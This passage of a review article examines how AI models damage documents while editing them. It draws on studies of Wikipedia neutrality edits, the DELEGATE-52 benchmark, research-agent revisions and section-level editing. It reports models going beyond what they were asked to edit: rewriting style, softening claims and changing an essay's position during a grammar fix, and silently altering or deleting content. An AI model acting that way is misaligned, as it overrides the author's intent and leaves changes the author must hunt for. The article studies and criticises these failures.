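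One passage said that, unfortunately, few residents of Java used a certain language, especially because they thought it was outdated. A Wikipedia editor changed only the word "Unfortunately". After writing a critique, GPT-4 also changed "rarely used" to "less commonly used" and replaced the residents' reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". GPT-4's version removes the bias, but it also loses the residents' reason and is vaguer about how rarely the language was used. Rewriting had a similar effect on some of the claims about cardiology.

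The editors' versions aren't a perfect standard, though. In a passage about a herbal medicine clinic, an editor changed the claim that the clinic "can treat" various conditions to "treats", which makes it stronger. GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat" or "provides services" instead, and both apply the policy better than the human edit.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of revisions, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, which had been told to limit its changes. The participants, who didn't know which was which, chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent in 65% of the comparisons with direct revisions and 57% of those with revisions that followed a critique.

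The crowdworkers may have been rewarding general polish. GPT-4 also tidied grammar and style, which could make a sentence seem more neutral without changing its bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models make these extra changes partly because developers train them to produce text that people in general like. Rewarding only a working program similarly encouraged the code models to rewrite.

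Nobody asked the writers of the 200 passages what they thought of either version, so the study doesn't measure their intent, but it does show why readers' preferences are a poor substitute for it. Readers who compare two versions for fluency and neutrality have no particular reason to penalise a lost detail or a softened claim, especially if they don't know that it mattered to the writer. This may not be a serious problem on Wikipedia, where contributors accept that others will rewrite their words. In a letter or an opinion piece, however, the author might refuse to sign the version that readers like best.

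### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. According to the document, interpreting an editing request too liberally is a mistake, and the model should point out other faults it notices without necessarily fixing them.

The grammar edit of the essay about perks and cons plainly breaks the first of these rules. Under the second, if the model doubts a claim that the author hasn't asked about, it can mention the problem and leave the sentence alone.

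OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, set the broad aim of meeting users' and developers' needs. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. The company's models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values.

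Following the instructions would have settled most of the cases above. "Revise for grammar" doesn't cover changing the word "cool", and "keep the user's voice and meaning" doesn't allow changing the essay's position. Instructions are less clear when a request includes other material, as when the models received expert feedback on an essay's arguments along with an instruction to fix its grammar. A student might want the model to act on that feedback or might want to handle it alone, and the simplest way to find out is to ask.

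### Leaving the decision to the author

A corrector that finds an error in someone's draft can flag it instead of editing or rewriting the passage. It marks the incorrect words, shows the evidence, and perhaps suggests a replacement. The author then decides what to do.

Leaving the correction to the writer is most useful when an argument depends on the error. One of the student essays opens with drivers who text, eat sandwiches and put on lipstick, and then names distracted driving as the main cause of deaths on American roads. Suppose a verifier found that distraction causes only a minority of these deaths. Changing "the main cause" to "one cause" would make the sentence true, but the opening would support a much weaker point. A rewrite would have to choose a new argument for the student, who might prefer to broaden the essay to cover all human error, or to keep the distracted drivers as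 an illustration and find a better reason for wanting self-driving cars.

Flagging also makes false alarms less harmful. In the cardiology study, the system changed some correct claims into errors because the verifier had wrongly rejected them. If the system had only flagged these claims, they would have stayed correct unless a doctor looked at the evidence and wrongly accepted the flag.

The price is the author's time. Suppose a draft has 50 claims, five of them wrong. At the rates that Mulakkayala and colleagues measured for their verifier (86% of errors caught, 27% of sound claims flagged), the expected numbers would be:

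Real errors flagged = 0.86 × 5 ≈ 4

Sound claims flagged = 0.27 × 45 ≈ 12

The author would have to check about 16 flags to find four errors, and would still miss the fifth. Authors are likely to switch off a tool that gives mostly false alarms, so a good verifier matters here too, even though its mistakes do less damage to the text.

Automatic edits also take time if the author checks them. Four changed words are quick to review, but 14 take longer. After a full rewrite, the author has to reread everything and remember what the draft said. Ashkinaze and colleagues expect GPT-4's extra changes to burden Wikipedia's volunteers in this way, though they didn't measure how long checking takes. An automatic correction saves time only if the author trusts it enough not to check it, which is reasonable for a misspelt name but much less so for a sentence the argument depends on.

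Some evidence suggests that writers keep more control when a model advises them than when it writes for them. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had a model generate much of their essay rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model did, but were about as satisfied with them. Those who had a model but used it only for information or advice, or not at all, gave ratings similar to the group without one. However, they chose how to use the model and may have been more confident writers to begin with.

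Authors are also not always the best judges of a flagged fact, since they made the error. The student who believed that distraction was the main cause of road deaths would need to read the figures and check their source to judge the correction, and that takes longer than clicking to accept it.

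## Long documents revised many times

A ledger or a research report may go through dozens of edits, and each edit starts from the result of the previous one. If a model damages a passage and nobody notices, later editors will treat the damaged text as part of the document.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how this damage builds up. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several editing tasks, and related files that the model doesn't need. They tested 19 models, the newest being GPT 5.4 from March 2026.

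The tasks were transformations, such as splitting an organisation's ledger into one file per type of expense or converting its amounts to euros, and none was a factual correction. The results therefore show how well a model preserves a document while working on it, not how well it finds and removes errors.

### Edits that should cancel out

Each task is paired with one that reverses it. After splitting the ledger, for example, the model has to merge the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. Each step is a separate session, so the model can't look back at the original. In the main experiment, it writes out the modified files in full each time.

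The reconstruction score compares the original document s with the version ŝ that remains after k interactions, or k/2 round trips:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity function, sim, for each field. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not change it.

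They used field-specific scores because generic measures did badly in a comparison on nearly 10,000 reconstructed documents. When the reconstruction was about as long as the original, even the best alternative, GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, had a correlation of only 0.474 with the field-specific score, which explains less than a quarter of the variation. Edit distance and word overlap reached about 0.40 and tended to penalise harmless changes. Model judges gave high scores to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors. So did embeddings, which Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure shifts of meaning in essays.

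This is a good reason to be wary of the automated preservation scores in many other experiments. But the field-specific programs can also miss errors, and a model that carries out only part of a task has less to reverse on the round trip. GPT 5.4 flagged about one in six of the steps it checked as incomplete, so the round-trip scores may be slightly too high.

### How the losses add up

If every revision loses the same fraction r of what remains, the share left after n revisions is:

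Share left = (1 − r)^n

A loss of 1% per revision leaves 82% after 20 revisions, and a loss of 3% leaves only 54%. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after its first round trip, which works out at about 2.9% per interaction:

r = 1 − √0.943 = 0.029

Share left after 20 interactions = (1 − 0.029)^20 = 0.56

The actual score was 71.5%. The next table shows the same comparison for six models, in percent. The last column is calculated on the assumption that every round trip does as much damage as the first.

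| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Calculated for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | less than 0.1 |

The top three models lost an average of 25% over 20 interactions. This loss is large, but smaller than it would have been with constant losses, and the difference grows with more interactions. After 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7%, whereas constant losses would have left about 5%.

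A worker who kept asking for new kinds of change might see a steeper decline than the table shows, because the tasks in the table repeat. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so a run of ten round trips has to reuse some of them. In a smaller test, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of a document when it repeated a single task ten times, compared with 66.9% when the tasks rotated.

Some documents are also more easily damaged than others. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% per round trip, which gives the same average first loss as GPT 5.4's. After ten round trips the average is about 65%, rather than the 56% it would be if all documents degraded equally, because half of them stay intact. A similar difference appears across fields. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python programs almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

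Average scores decline smoothly, but most of the loss comes from sudden failures in individual runs. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip account for 81% of GPT 5.4's losses and 86% of those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. By the twentieth interaction, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had had at least one such drop. Someone who stops checking because the first few edits are clean could easily miss a later one that damages the document.

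Scores were lower on longer documents. In a test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files from the main experiment raised the model's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

All these figures are for models released between November 2024 and March 2026. Over those 16 months, OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% (GPT 4o) to 71.5% (GPT 5.4), so later models, which the study doesn't cover, probably lose less.

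### Deletion and silent alteration

A document can lose content because the model drops it or because the model gets it wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the elements of each document, such as ledger entries or ingredients, before and after a round trip:

Coverage = the smaller of (elements after / elements before) and 1

Deletion = 1 − coverage

Alteration = coverage − reconstruction score

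If a ledger starts with 20 entries, comes back with 18 and scores 0.70, deleted entries account for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss and altered entries for the other 0.20.

In the 38 fields where such counts make sense, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, it accounted for only 22% to 27%. The stronger models mostly returned the right number of entries, but some of the entries were wrong.

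The count probably understates deletion, because a model that drops one real entry and invents another leaves the total unchanged. The models also looked more alike in a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type. Deletion made up 28% of Claude 4.6 Opus's failures and 43% of GPT 4o's. This analysis counts failures regardless of size, so both sets of figures can be right. In both, alteration is the larger problem for the better models.

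For a person who knows the document, altered text is probably worse than deleted text. A ledger that has shrunk by a third looks wrong at a glance, but finding an altered amount means comparing the entries with the original. A fact-checking system, however, is more likely to miss a deletion, because it checks only the text that remains.

### Why file and code tools didn't help

A model with the right tools can change one entry with a line of code and leave the rest of the document unchanged, rather than writing it all out. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about six points on average. The figures in the table are percentages.

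| Model | Score after 20 interactions, no tools | With tools | Edits made by writing files | Edits made by running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 49 | 45 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 47 | 39 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 81 | 15 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 75 | 10 |

Most of the remaining edits combined the two methods. GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1 usually rewrote whole files, so they still faced the risks of regeneration, and their longer sessions gave them two to nearly five times as much text to read. The two newer models used code far more often, and having tools hurt their performance less, but four models are too few to show that using code was the reason.

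The tasks left little room for small edits. Laban and colleagues had excluded any that a short program could do. Splitting a ledger by type of expense moves every entry, whereas correcting a year would change only one. The tool kit also had no command for replacing one given piece of text with another, although a model could do this through Python. So the experiment shows that giving a model tools doesn't guarantee careful editing, but it hardly tests minimal edits.

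Some coding agents can edit a file by exact replacement. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes this command in Claude Code and Mistral Vibe. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool returns an error if the old text matches more than one place. The replacement can still be wrong, but the command can't accidentally change the rest of the file.

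### Microsoft's clarification and automatic checks

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, because their paper's title had drawn so much attention. They say that their simple tool setup doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage through verification, specialised tools and human oversight. They call the benchmark a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get useful results. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, which matches the five best models in the original experiment. For Python, they put it at less than 1%.

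Microsoft gives no figures for how much the extra checks help, but *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports some for a narrower problem. Its system recomputes the numbers in a research paper as an agent edits it. When the check ran automatically at each edit, none of the planted errors survived in any of the 24 test papers. When the agent had the same rules in its prompt but could choose whether to run the check, it did no better than with no check. Sending a message after a bad edit worked as well as blocking the edit. These results strongly support automatic verification where a program can recompute the right answer, but a program can't do that for most sentences in a report.

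Other systems restrict the edit in advance. *RevGuard* (2026) describes one that sets a contract on what an edit may change and doesn't let the agent widen it during the edit. The contract can be too broad to stop unwanted changes or so narrow that it blocks useful work, much as RARR's size limit blocked some necessary rewrites. The system in *PatchWrite* (2026) confines each change to a short passage of a manuscript and restores the last good version if the result fails its checks.

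### Research reports revised after feedback

Unlike the tasks in DELEGATE-52, a request to improve a report has no exact opposite. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more ordinary kind of revision on five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each research question came with an expert's list of points that a good report should cover. A model judge scored each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered.

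After the first draft, the agent received one of three kinds of simulated feedback: a request for a point the draft had missed (content feedback), a request for a change such as adding bullet points (format feedback), or only an instruction to reflect on its report and revise it. The break rate is the share of points at least partly covered in the draft that scored lower after the revision. All figures in the table are percentages.

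| Agent | Requested point fully covered | Break rate: content feedback | Format feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

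The agents nearly always added what the user wanted, but total coverage still tended to fall because they damaged other points. If a draft covers 12 points and the user asks for a thirteenth, a break rate of 30% means the revision gains one point and damages three or four others, though some of these fall only from full to partial coverage. Under content feedback, coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, by 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points depending on the agent and the set of questions. FactCorrector's rewrites of short answers similarly lost correct claims while fixing wrong ones.

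Each agent's break rate, averaged over the three kinds of feedback, is between 16% and 28%. Inconsistent judging may account for part of this. If the judge scores the same text differently on two readings, some points it first marked as covered will seem to get worse even in an unchanged report, and some missing points will seem to appear, which inflates the success rate. But this inconsistency can't easily explain why break rates averaged 31% after content feedback and only 13% after a request to reflect, since the same kind of judge scored both.

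Chen and colleagues also measured the share of cited claims that the cited pages supported. That share fell by 10 to 17 points for OpenAI's agent and by 4 to 6 points for DR Tulu after content feedback. It fell by 9 to 20 points for OpenAI's agent even after format feedback, which gave no reason to change the sources. Perplexity's agent did worst when asked to reflect, because 68% of its revised reports had no citations.

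Further rounds of revision didn't repair the damage. Over four drafts, the agents kept fulfilling about 90% of the latest requests but undid some of the earlier ones. By the last draft, Perplexity's agent satisfied only 66% of all the requests it had received, even though it still had the earlier feedback. However, three of the agents broke fewer points in later drafts, with their average break rate falling from 33% to 21%, and their coverage slowly increased.

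When several requests came in one message, agents fulfilled them about as reliably as single requests and broke less of the existing report. This favours sending corrections together rather than one at a time, at least with agents that rewrite the report at every turn.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 of the questions. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other handed the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. With OpenAI's agent, the plan cut the break rate under content feedback from 29.6% to 16.1%, and the separate model cut it to 10.7%. But the share of supported citations fell by 26.3 percentage points with the plan and 30.4 with the separate model, compared with 22.2 without a remedy, so the remedies evidently preserved more of the reports' content without preserving the evidence for it.

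The agents ran on models such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are several generations old, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

### Editing one section at a time

The Chinese company Meituan designed its research agent partly to avoid rewriting whole reports. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes how separate agents research and write the sections. A global editor then reads the assembled draft and lists the changes needed, and each local editor revises only its own section.

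The LongCat team compared unedited drafts with versions revised in one, two or three rounds by an enhanced editor, which also had source excerpts and instructions to check facts. On the DeepResearchBench II test, the average score fell from 55.87 to 55.15 after one round and rose to 58.38 after three. On the ResearchRubrics test, it fell from 85.91 to 85.18 after one round and ended at 86.00. Repeated local editing didn't produce the steady decline seen in DELEGATE-52, but three rounds on small sets of questions are a much milder test. A report can also lose details without losing points if the scoring list doesn't mention them.

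The edits could help or harm a report. In a report on online learning, a table described one study as covering the "Arab Region" with 3,348 participants. The editor changed this to Jordan, with 280 students and 50 faculty members, which matched the detailed discussion elsewhere in the report. The score rose by 1.59 points. In a report on universal basic income, the editor gave the pilot schemes clearer sections but weakened the attribution of the figures. The report gained a point for structure but lost a more heavily weighted one for citations, so its score fell by 1.25.

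The scores should be read with some caution because the judge sometimes gave an edited report new credit for facts that were already in the draft. In a report on metal forming, most of the newly credited facts had already been in the draft.

The local edits also left a broken cross-reference in a report on portfolio management. Two sections covered the same research findings, so the global editor had one cut to a short mention that referred readers to "S1.5" for the details. "S1.5" was the system's internal label for the other section and didn't appear in that section's heading in the finished report.
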